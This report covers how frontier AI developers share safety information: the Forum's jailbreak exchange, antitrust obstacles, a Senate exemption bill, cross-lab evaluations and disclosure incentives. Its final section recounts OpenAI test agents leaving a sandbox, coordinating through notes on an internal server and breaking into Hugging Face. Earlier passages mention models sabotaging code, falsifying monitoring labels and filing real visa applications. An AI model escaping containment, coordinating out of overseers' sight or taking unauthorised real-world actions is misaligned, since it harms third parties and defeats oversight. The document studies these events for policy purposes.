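In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared information in all three categories. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions that either a student or an attacker might ask. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May.

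The May brief adds that shared information led to concrete improvements at member companies. This is plausible, since a list of working jailbreaks is useful to anyone trying to block them. But the Forum has not published how many reports members exchanged, who contributed them or how quickly the recipients acted, and it has not described any accident that the exchange prevented.

Figures on each member's contributions would be especially useful, because they would show whether members were using one another's lessons without disclosing their own, like the five developers in the earlier example. One or two members might be supplying nearly everything without outsiders knowing. It is also unclear whether the companies had told one another privately, or told nobody, about the undisclosed incidents that surfaced after the OpenAI break-in of summer 2026, although the Forum's exchange had been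 running for more than a year by then.

It is reasonable to keep the contents of reports secret, because a leaked jailbreak could help an attacker, but this does not justify hiding the number of reports. The European Medicines Agency publishes counts of the redactions it accepts without revealing the redacted text, and the Forum could publish similar counts of its members' contributions.

### Talks about model copying

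Antitrust law became an issue for the exchange in 2026, when members wanted to discuss distillation, which is training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies often legitimately distill their own models. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published evidence that outsiders were distilling their models on a large scale without permission.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that distillation was a safety problem because the student model acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the student's developer then releases it openly, anyone can misuse those abilities. He also testified, as Just Security reports, that American models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six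 months.

One company can easily miss a distillation campaign that several companies could detect together. Suppose a foreign developer opens 3,000 accounts, 1,000 at each of three American companies, and keeps the traffic on each account low enough to look normal. If the three companies compared the network addresses behind their suspicious accounts, they might find the same few hundred on every list.

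According to Just Security, Meserole testified that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". They probably treat the two topics differently because companies can identify distillation by comparing evidence, but to counter it they might have to agree on which customers to cut off or how widely to release a new model. Competitors take a much greater legal risk when they make such decisions together.

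Antitrust law may not be the only obstacle, and a company that does not want to share can use legal advice as an excuse. The Just Security article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation, even though its authors helped develop the proposal behind the Senate bill and so have reason to stress the legal problem. OpenAI, a member of the Forum, seems less worried about the law. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested each other's public models in 2025.

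### Why the law distrusts agreements between competitors

Antitrust law exists because competitors can often make more money by cooperating at their customers' expense. Suppose two companies each charge $20 a month for a chatbot and are considering cutting the price to $15 to win customers from each other. If they agree to stay at $20, both protect their profits and every customer pays $5 a month more. They may not even need an agreement if each regularly tells the other what it plans to charge, because each can then see that the other would match any cut.

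Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a plaintiff must show that the companies agreed on something. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

Felstead explains that courts judge agreements in one of two ways. Some kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", examining the facts to decide whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

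Exchanging safety findings would normally fall under the rule of reason. If one developer tells another about a jailbreak, both can fix it, and neither learns anything that would help it charge more. Other safety information is more sensitive. The table applies Felstead's analysis to what developers might exchange, and its ratings are rough judgements.

| Information | What a rival could learn from it | Antitrust risk |
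|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak, or the lesson from an incident | Almost nothing about prices or plans | Low |
| Signs that an account is copying a model | Who some of the customers are, unless the company removes their identities | Low to moderate |
| Test scores for an unreleased model | How good the next product is, and perhaps when it will be ready | Moderate |
| Release dates and prices | Whether it can afford to wait or charge more | High |

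The exchange's safety purpose is not in itself a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because courts applying the rule of reason consider only effects on competition. Developers that exchange jailbreaks can still argue that doing so benefits competition, because safer models are better products. They would have much more trouble defending an agreement to release no models for six months, however dangerous the models were.

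Felstead concludes that most safety cooperation, including the sharing of incident reports, would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but that uncertainty still deters companies. Even a company that wins can spend years and a great deal of money on the case. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue as well as the federal government, and a plaintiff who wins can usually collect three times the actual loss.

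On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The case concerns a slowdown, not an exchange of safety findings, but it gives a cautious lawyer at any of these companies a good reason to ask who will attend before approving a meeting with a competitor.

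### The existing ways to reduce the risk

In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. This probably hurt AI developers less than participants in the debate suggest. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies presumed to be lawful, but these mostly suited smaller companies. One covered collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another protected joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. An exchange among most of the leading AI developers would have had trouble meeting either condition. The greater loss was the guidelines' general explanation of how the agencies would analyse a collaboration.

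Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how it would respond to a proposed arrangement. This often takes months, too long for an urgent warning. A third option is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. It guarantees that courts will judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of the venture can limit damages to the actual loss. But the guarantee covers only work under a contract, so it would suit a standing arrangement like the Forum's better than a hurried call between two engineers.

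The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller believes such options leave developers more room than the argument over a waiver implies, according to the summary of Miller's views in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for going further. In April 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Some companies remained nervous because the statement could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted private companies from antitrust law when they exchanged signs of an attack or ways of defending against it. Just Security suggests that the Act may have changed little about what was legal, but that it made the law far clearer.

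Developers might be able to use the 2015 Act to share the network address of a hacker who tried to steal a model. But the Act was not written to cover harmful behavior by AI models, and its language is a much poorer fit for a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a virus.

### What the Schiff-Banks bill would allow

US Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would extend this approach to AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would create an antitrust exemption for exchanging information and jointly delaying AI systems.

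**Covered risks.** The exemption applies only to six risks. In simplified form, they are that an AI system could:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including through distillation, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure;
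- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down;
- improve itself, or help to improve other AI, in a way that makes one of these outcomes substantially more likely;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a danger or benefits one of the four countries.

The list covers risks that arise in training and testing as well as in public use. It also refers to the potential for harm, so companies could discuss near misses. The agents' attack on Epoch AI's website would probably qualify, because the agents were escaping their operator's control. Many other harms would not qualify. For example, two companies discussing why their chatbots give bad medical advice would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

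Under the bill, companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it. The bill's definition of "exclusive" lets an insubstantial part of the action serve another purpose. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its testers. The clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information.

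Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would not need approval, but they would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice naming the risk and the scope of the restriction.

An example shows why companies might want this clause. A recent executive order asked developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. Suppose three developers would each be willing to allow 90 days, but none wants to release two months later than the others. They could all agree to wait 90 days, but without an exemption, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it *per se*.

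This is the riskiest part of the bill for customers. The bill exempts the notice from freedom-of-information requests, so users might never learn why a product was late. The ban on price-fixing and boycotts is attached to the information clause and does not mention coordinated delay. Companies that used a delay to keep prices up would still lose the antitrust exemption, because safety would not be their only purpose, but someone would have to find out and sue.

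**Use limitation.** A company that receives information or assistance would be exempt only if it used what it received to address a covered risk and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. This resembles the Forum's list of permitted uses, except that a company that broke the rule would lose its legal protection.

**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company can raise it only after it has been taken to court. The company must then prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. The 2015 Act required a cybersecurity purpose but not an exclusive one. A developer might have to hand over internal messages to establish its motives, and one careless remark about a rival's launch could weaken its case. The rule protects customers well, but it leaves much of the legal uncertainty that the bill is meant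 to remove.

The attorney general could seek an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not protect a company that failed to prove its purpose. It also would not apply if the attorney general showed that the cooperation was likely to increase the covered risks overall. This could happen if several American developers delayed their models in good faith while a less careful competitor took the lead.

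### Where the bill and the agencies stand

Schiff and Banks had proposed similar text on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). That version would have protected exchanges of information about a coordinated delay, while the later bill also protects agreements to carry one out.

The exemption's progress since then is hard to follow. On 15 September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed source who said the proposal had gone into the defence bill, but rated the odds of Congress passing any AI proposal by the end of the year as slim. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services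 Committee had passed another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). There was no sign by early December that the exemption had become law.

The agencies do not appear to have issued guidance on AI safety either. They have asked for public comments on replacing the 2000 guidelines, and in April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. But its officials became less sympathetic once the companies started talking about slowing down. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The Law360 headline *Trump Admin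 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that others in the administration agreed.

### The case against an exemption

Ferguson's objection deserves to be taken seriously. Complying with regulation can be expensive, which hurts small companies more than large ones. If the large companies can also agree on how fast to develop their products, they face less competition from both newcomers and one another. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao reach a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the industry's request as "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

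In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust specialists whether competitors that slow or coordinate the release of new AI should receive special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that a statute would soon be obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. The most common view was that the rule of reason is good enough but that guidance would be welcome, especially if the agencies answered requests promptly.

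These experts were answering a question about slowing down, so their answers count mainly against the clause on coordinated delay. The case for exempting exchanges of information is stronger. Customers have little to lose when developers warn one another about jailbreaks, and the bill excludes the exchanges that would harm customers most. Congress could pass only the exemption for information exchanges. A joint pause would then require further legislation, but the bill would avoid the most obvious opportunity for abuse.

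Guidance alone would be cheaper and quicker than a statute. Its weakness is that it does not bind private plaintiffs, as companies noticed after the 2014 statement on cybersecurity. The subscribers' lawsuit shows that this is a practical concern.

### Why a duty would work differently from permission

An antitrust exemption would remove only one of a company's reasons for staying silent. In the earlier example, a company that disclosed a flaw lost 5 units and gained 2. If antitrust advice accounted for 1 of the 5, an exemption would reduce the loss to 4, and the company would still have a net loss of 2 and no reason to disclose. An exemption helps most when a company already wants to share and only its lawyers are stopping it. That may be true of information about distillation, where each company wants to protect its own models, but it is much less likely to be true of an embarrassing near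 miss.

A legal duty also deals with the antitrust problem more directly. Section 1 applies to agreements, and a company that sends its rivals a report because a statute requires it has not agreed to anything with them. Felstead argues that a contract among developers to stop work when a model fails a safety test could be illegal *per se*, but that developers that stopped because the law required it would not violate antitrust law. The same reasoning should apply to sharing, so a company that sent exactly what the statute required would not have to prove that its motives were pure. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, it would.

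Even the subscribers suing the four companies accept this distinction. Their complaint is about private agreement, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The protection would cover only what the duty required. If the law required engineers from competing companies to meet every month, and they discussed launch dates over lunch, those conversations would be as risky as they are now. A vague duty would also bring back some of the uncertainty, because companies would have to guess which disclosures it required and which were voluntary.

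The harder problem is that developers could coordinate without any agreement. Suppose a law made them send one another the dangerous-capability scores of every unreleased model. The leader might learn that its nearest rival was six months behind and decide it could postpone its own release or keep its prices high. Courts have held that companies do not violate section 1 merely by watching and adapting to one another, so a duty to share could weaken competition in a way that antitrust law cannot punish. Some people would welcome slower releases, but they would presumably want a government to make that decision openly.

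A clearinghouse could prevent much of this by passing on the lesson without the score, the model's name or its expected release date. Urgent warnings about flaws would still go out at once, while test results could wait until the model was on sale. Legislators would also have to decide who receives the information. Governments sometimes make a dominant firm share data so that smaller competitors can catch up. A law that required the leading AI developers to share only with one another could have the opposite effect, because they would gain safety knowledge that newcomers could not obtain.

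## Sharing the results of dangerous-capability evaluations

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published what they found. They looked for misbehaviour, such as helping with obvious misuse, and did not exchange results on whether an unrestricted model could help build a weapon. A second, more formal agreement fell through in 2026. Developers publish some results of dangerous-capability evaluations and give governments more, but they test in such different ways that the results are hard to compare. A duty to share results could also discourage companies from testing, because they would have to disclose whatever they found. It would work better if companies were also required to test.

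### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings in late August 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around the models because these would have interfered with the tests. The models retained their training to refuse dangerous requests.

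OpenAI reported mixed results for the Claude models. They were very good at keeping a password secret when a user tried to trick them into revealing it. They resisted jailbreaks slightly less well than o3 and o4-mini. On some factual tests they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas OpenAI's models refused less often and made more false statements.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, such as making drugs. VentureBeat reports that the Claude models were better at subtle sabotage, and that Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because of problems with its testing tools.

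Each company saw little that a paying customer could not have seen. OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, which lets outside programmers send prompts to a model and receive its answers. It did not test unreleased models or versions without trained-in refusals, so it could not measure what the Claude models could do if someone removed their safeguards. OpenAI said it aimed to find out what models tend to do, not to estimate how likely real harm was.

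The exchange was still useful. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed problems it was already working on, but that some covered situations it had not prioritized, such as whistleblowing. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August, so Anthropic's report described models that OpenAI was already replacing.

### A second agreement that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to repeating the exercise in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a proposed legally binding agreement that would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones. Each company would have promised not to keep the other's data.

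Nobody has publicly explained why the deal failed. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests two plausible obstacles. One is distillation, which already worried the Frontier Model Forum's members. A tester could collect thousands of the rival model's answers and use them to train its own model. The other is liability. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing of a danger, the warning becomes evidence against the company. A company can avoid this by not inviting the rival to test.

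Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, has called for rival developers to review one another's models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk also suggested the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety. Review before release would be more useful than the 2025 exercise because the developer could still fix what the reviewers found, but it would also show competitors a product not yet on sale.

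A developer does not always need an agreement to test a rival's public model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI. But a developer does need the rival's cooperation to test an unreleased model or one without safeguards, the versions that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

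### What developers publish and what governments receive

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues compared the disclosures of six companies in early 2025 and found very different practices (*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, 2025).

OpenAI gave the most detail. The system card for its o1 model reported scores on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks before and after OpenAI added safeguards. Anthropic reported whether a version of its model that rarely refused had crossed set thresholds, but not how well the finished model's safeguards worked. Google reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta published one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, saying it had found no meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. DeepSeek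 and Alibaba reported no such tests.

These companies have since replaced all of those models, and some may now disclose more. But the survey shows that disclosure can be uneven when each company decides for itself what to report. A competitor could have learned something from OpenAI's card but almost nothing from Meta's.

Governments can receive a fuller account. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the AI Act, must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report explains which risks the developer assessed, how it tested for them and why it considers the model safe enough to release. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. It does not require developers to send their Model Reports to one another, so other developers see at most a published summary.

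An early draft of the Code, which Bowen and colleagues quote, would have required each report to compare the model's risk with and without safeguards. The AI Act also lets the authorities evaluate a model themselves, with access to its source code if necessary, so they do not have to rely entirely on the developer's account.

Independent evaluators are a third audience for these results. In a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, six American companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026) and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord also covers internal controls and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

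In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. METR will publish its conclusions. It had already reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. METR says that for this review Anthropic gave it the unredacted text and an internal critique, and let it interview key employees.

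This arrangement lets outsiders check a developer's claims without giving its secrets to a competitor. How well it works depends on what the evaluators may publish. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. Drug companies made similar arguments to the European Medicines Agency, which rejected most of the redactions they proposed. An AI evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access is in a much weaker position than the agency to refuse such requests.

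### Why results are hard to compare

If two developers both report that their model scored 40% on a test of biological knowledge, the models may still be very different, for example because the companies wrote different questions. Even the same questions may suit one company's models better. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI took conversations in which its testers had gotten particular models to break their instructions, and replayed them to the others. This could show whether the Claude models shared those weaknesses, but not whether they had different ones.

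Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult task in 20% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. A developer that allows one attempt will expect a success rate of 20%. A developer that allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works will expect:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89%

The model is the same in both cases. A determined attacker can try many times, so the higher figure is usually the better guide to danger.

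The third reason is that safeguards affect what a test measures. Testing a model that never refuses measures its knowledge, while testing the finished product shows how much of that knowledge a user can get. Bowen and colleagues demonstrated the difference with questions about dangerous chemistry. To estimate knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice questions, which the models nearly always answered. They then rewrote the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

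| Model | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge, but GPT-4o gave it out far more readily. If a user got past its safeguards, o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini, but someone who saw only the last column would think the two were equally safe. With only 39 requests, small differences in that column mean little, but the gap between GPT-4o and the rest is too large to be due to chance.

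Grading can also distort a comparison. OpenAI used an AI system to mark answers in its jailbreak test. One prompt asked how a landlord could disguise discrimination against families and disabled people. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Claude Opus 4, which told the landlord to judge every applicant by the same lawful criteria. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that such errors, which nobody could have detected from the scores alone, explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

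### From a threshold to a transcript

A duty to share evaluations could therefore require very different amounts of detail. The table uses the earlier imaginary test, in which a model answers 150 of 200 questions about growing a dangerous virus. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| What the developer shares | Use to another developer | Help to an attacker | Risk of spoiling the test | Help to a rival's products |
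|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the model crossed a danger threshold | A reason to check its own models | Low | None | Low |
| The score, 150 out of 200 | A comparison, if it knows the method | Low to moderate, since it shows which model to try | None | Moderate, since it shows how far ahead the leader is |
| The method, including tools and number of attempts | A way to improve its own tests | Moderate, if it includes ways round refusals | Low | Moderate to high |
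| The 200 questions | The chance to run the same test | Moderate | High | Low |
| Transcripts of the model's answers | A way to check the grading and see how the model succeeded | High | High | High |

A notice that a model has crossed a threshold is easy to send and reveals little, but it can be valuable because frontier models improve in similar ways and a rival may be only months from the same point. Such a warning would fit the existing "capabilities of concern" category in the Forum's exchange. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the recipient also needs to know roughly what the crossed threshold means. Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies publish at least this much and give the detailed methods and results to government institutes, which would write public summaries.

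Test methods are probably the most useful thing for developers to share. If a developer learns that a model did much better with a search tool and ten attempts, it can test its own models the same way, using its own questions. However, a technique that draws out a model's abilities in a test may also be commercially valuable, because it may make the model more useful to customers. A law could limit this problem by requiring developers to describe the test conditions, such as the number of attempts and the kinds of tools, but not to hand over the software.

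Sharing the questions themselves would make results much easier to compare, at least for a while. Suppose 50 of the 200 questions end up in the training data of a model that would otherwise answer 45% correctly. If it has memorised those 50 answers and gets 45% of the rest right, its score will be:

(50 + 0.45 × 150) ÷ 200 = 59%

The leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. It could also allow a worse error, making the model look safer than it is, because the developer may prefer a low score on this test, unlike on most AI benchmarks. The developer could train the model to refuse the 50 leaked questions, and the score would fall to (0.45 × 150) ÷ 200, or 34%, even though the model's underlying knowledge was unchanged.

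An independent body could avoid both problems by keeping the questions secret and running them on every developer's models. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of something similar. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests run inside cryptographically secure environments, which in principle let a tester put private questions to a private model without revealing either to the other side. If this works at scale, developers could compare results without exchanging test items.

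Transcripts are the best evidence, but also the most dangerous to share. A rival could use them to spot grading errors like the one about the landlord. But a correct answer to a question about growing a virus tells the reader how to do it, and a rival could also use a large set of answers for distillation. Developers have little reason to send transcripts to competitors when an evaluator such as METR or a government institute could read them and report any errors.

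A developer that waited until release to report even that its model had crossed a capability threshold would keep its plans secret, but rivals would have less time to prepare. With that delay, proposals for developers to pause together when a model fails a test would not work. A clearinghouse could receive the report immediately and decide how much to pass on.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

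All of this assumes that developers have results to share. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show how a duty to disclose results can leave developers with fewer of them.

In the model, a company does not know how much harm its product will cause, but it can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the company announces good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never ran a test. If disclosure is compulsory, the company can no longer hide a bad result, so a test is worth less to it.

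An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Six developers each sell an AI model that has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw. A test that would reveal the flaw costs 10 for four of them and 50 for the other two, which are small and have no testing staff. Each developer's profit before the cost of testing depends on what customers believe about its model:

| Customers' estimate of the chance of a flaw | Profit |
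|---|---|
| 0% | 144 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 75% | 81 |
| 100% | 64 |

Without a duty to disclose, the four larger developers test their models and the two small ones do not. On average, two of the larger developers find no flaw and announce it, two find a flaw and say nothing, and one of the two untested models has a flaw. Three of the four silent developers therefore have a flawed model, so customers put the chance that a silent developer's model is flawed at 75%, and a silent developer earns 81. A developer that tests is equally likely to earn 144 or 81, so testing raises its expected earnings by (144 + 81) ÷ 2 − 81 = 31.5. Only the larger developers test because a test costs them 10, while it costs a small developer 50.

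**With a duty to disclose.** Customers now know that a silent developer has not tested, so they put the chance of a flaw at 50% and it earns 100. A developer that tests has an equal chance of earning 144 or 64. The value of the test is its average profit after disclosing the result, minus its profit if it does not test:

(144 + 64) ÷ 2 − 100 = 4

The test costs at least 10, so nobody runs it. The duty to share was supposed to reveal two hidden flaws, but now even the developers responsible do not know about them.

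Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory disclosure can be better or worse than voluntary disclosure, because it makes better use of what companies know but gives them less incentive to find out more. The result also depends on liability law. If companies must fully compensate customers for any harm, regardless of fault, customers in the model no longer care about the risk and the disclosure rule makes no difference. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a related analysis, likewise finds that the choice between compulsory disclosure and reliance on lawsuits depends partly on how much liability the company faces.

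### How well the argument fits AI

Drug companies have to run trials to get a product approved, so they cannot stop testing altogether to avoid reporting the results. The argument that a reporting duty discourages testing is more relevant to frontier developers, who generally have more freedom to choose their own tests.

But developers also test for their own benefit. Finding a flaw that it can fix before release helps a developer sell a better product, even if it has to disclose what it found, so a disclosure duty would discourage less testing than it otherwise would. This incentive is strongest for problems that customers notice, such as false answers, and weaker for dangerous capabilities. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets loses nothing if it can also explain how to grow a virus. The developer is more likely to worry that a bad result will mean expensive safeguards, a delayed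 release or a lawsuit, all of which it can avoid for a time by not testing.

The model also leaves out the main reason for sharing among developers, which is that a warning about one AI system can help the developers of others. Polinsky and Shavell assume that every company makes a different product, so customers learn nothing about one company's product from another's result. When other developers can use a result, disclosing it benefits society more, but developers may also wait for one another's results, as drug companies seem to have done.

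### What a duty to test would add

If the law required all six developers in the example to test and disclose, the tests would reveal three flaws on average. No developer could avoid bad news by choosing not to test. But the tests would cost 140 in total (4 × 10 + 2 × 50), and the two small developers would pay 100 of that. A legislature could exempt the small developers, which would risk missing one flaw, or it could pay an independent body to test their models.

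Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is poisonous. Such rules give companies no additional reason to investigate anything the rules don't cover.

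An AI law would have the same gap, and the gap would probably widen faster. A rule requiring tests for help with biological weapons would not have led anyone to check whether an agent would leave a broken practice site and submit visa applications to the real one. By the time a regulator added that test, developers would be selling models with new abilities.

Developers could also comply with a testing rule with little effort. A developer that ran a test once, when ten attempts would probably have exposed a danger, could truthfully report finding nothing. The law would need to set a minimum effort, and someone would have to check that the developer had met it. That is difficult when good testing depends on judgement. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that many questions remain about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

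It would therefore make sense to let someone other than the developer choose at least some of the tests. An evaluator with access to a company's models and staff can investigate suspicions that the rules don't cover, and does not lose sales if they prove correct. The evaluator would need secure funding and the right to report its findings to an authority without the company's permission. Developers should also have to register their tests in advance, as sponsors of clinical trials do.

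## The AI incidents of 2026 and the reporting laws they tested

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said state law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules did not oblige it to share the lessons with other developers. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed real visa applications and sent the police a false tip. The same month, the White House demanded that developers report such incidents immediately, but the demand has no legal force. In both cases, other developers learned what had gone wrong mainly because the company involved chose to publish it.

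### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models were supposed to hack, but according to the broadcaster KQED, they were not told to leave the sandbox. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part.

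The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. In a technical report, OpenAI traced it to 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages. It failed, but it left a file on the server. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

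| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents used the package server to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the server, and activity on the research network set off an alarm | On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
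| 4–6 July | The server failed under heavy use, and OpenAI took it offline and closed the gaps it had found | OpenAI's incident responders, and JFrog, which makes the server's software |
| 8–13 July | With tests running again, agents found a new way out and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published a notice | The public, but not who was responsible |
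| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated another alarm and linked it to the breach | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone, in outline |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff described the attack at Black Hat, a security conference | Other developers, in more detail |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | Everyone, in detail |

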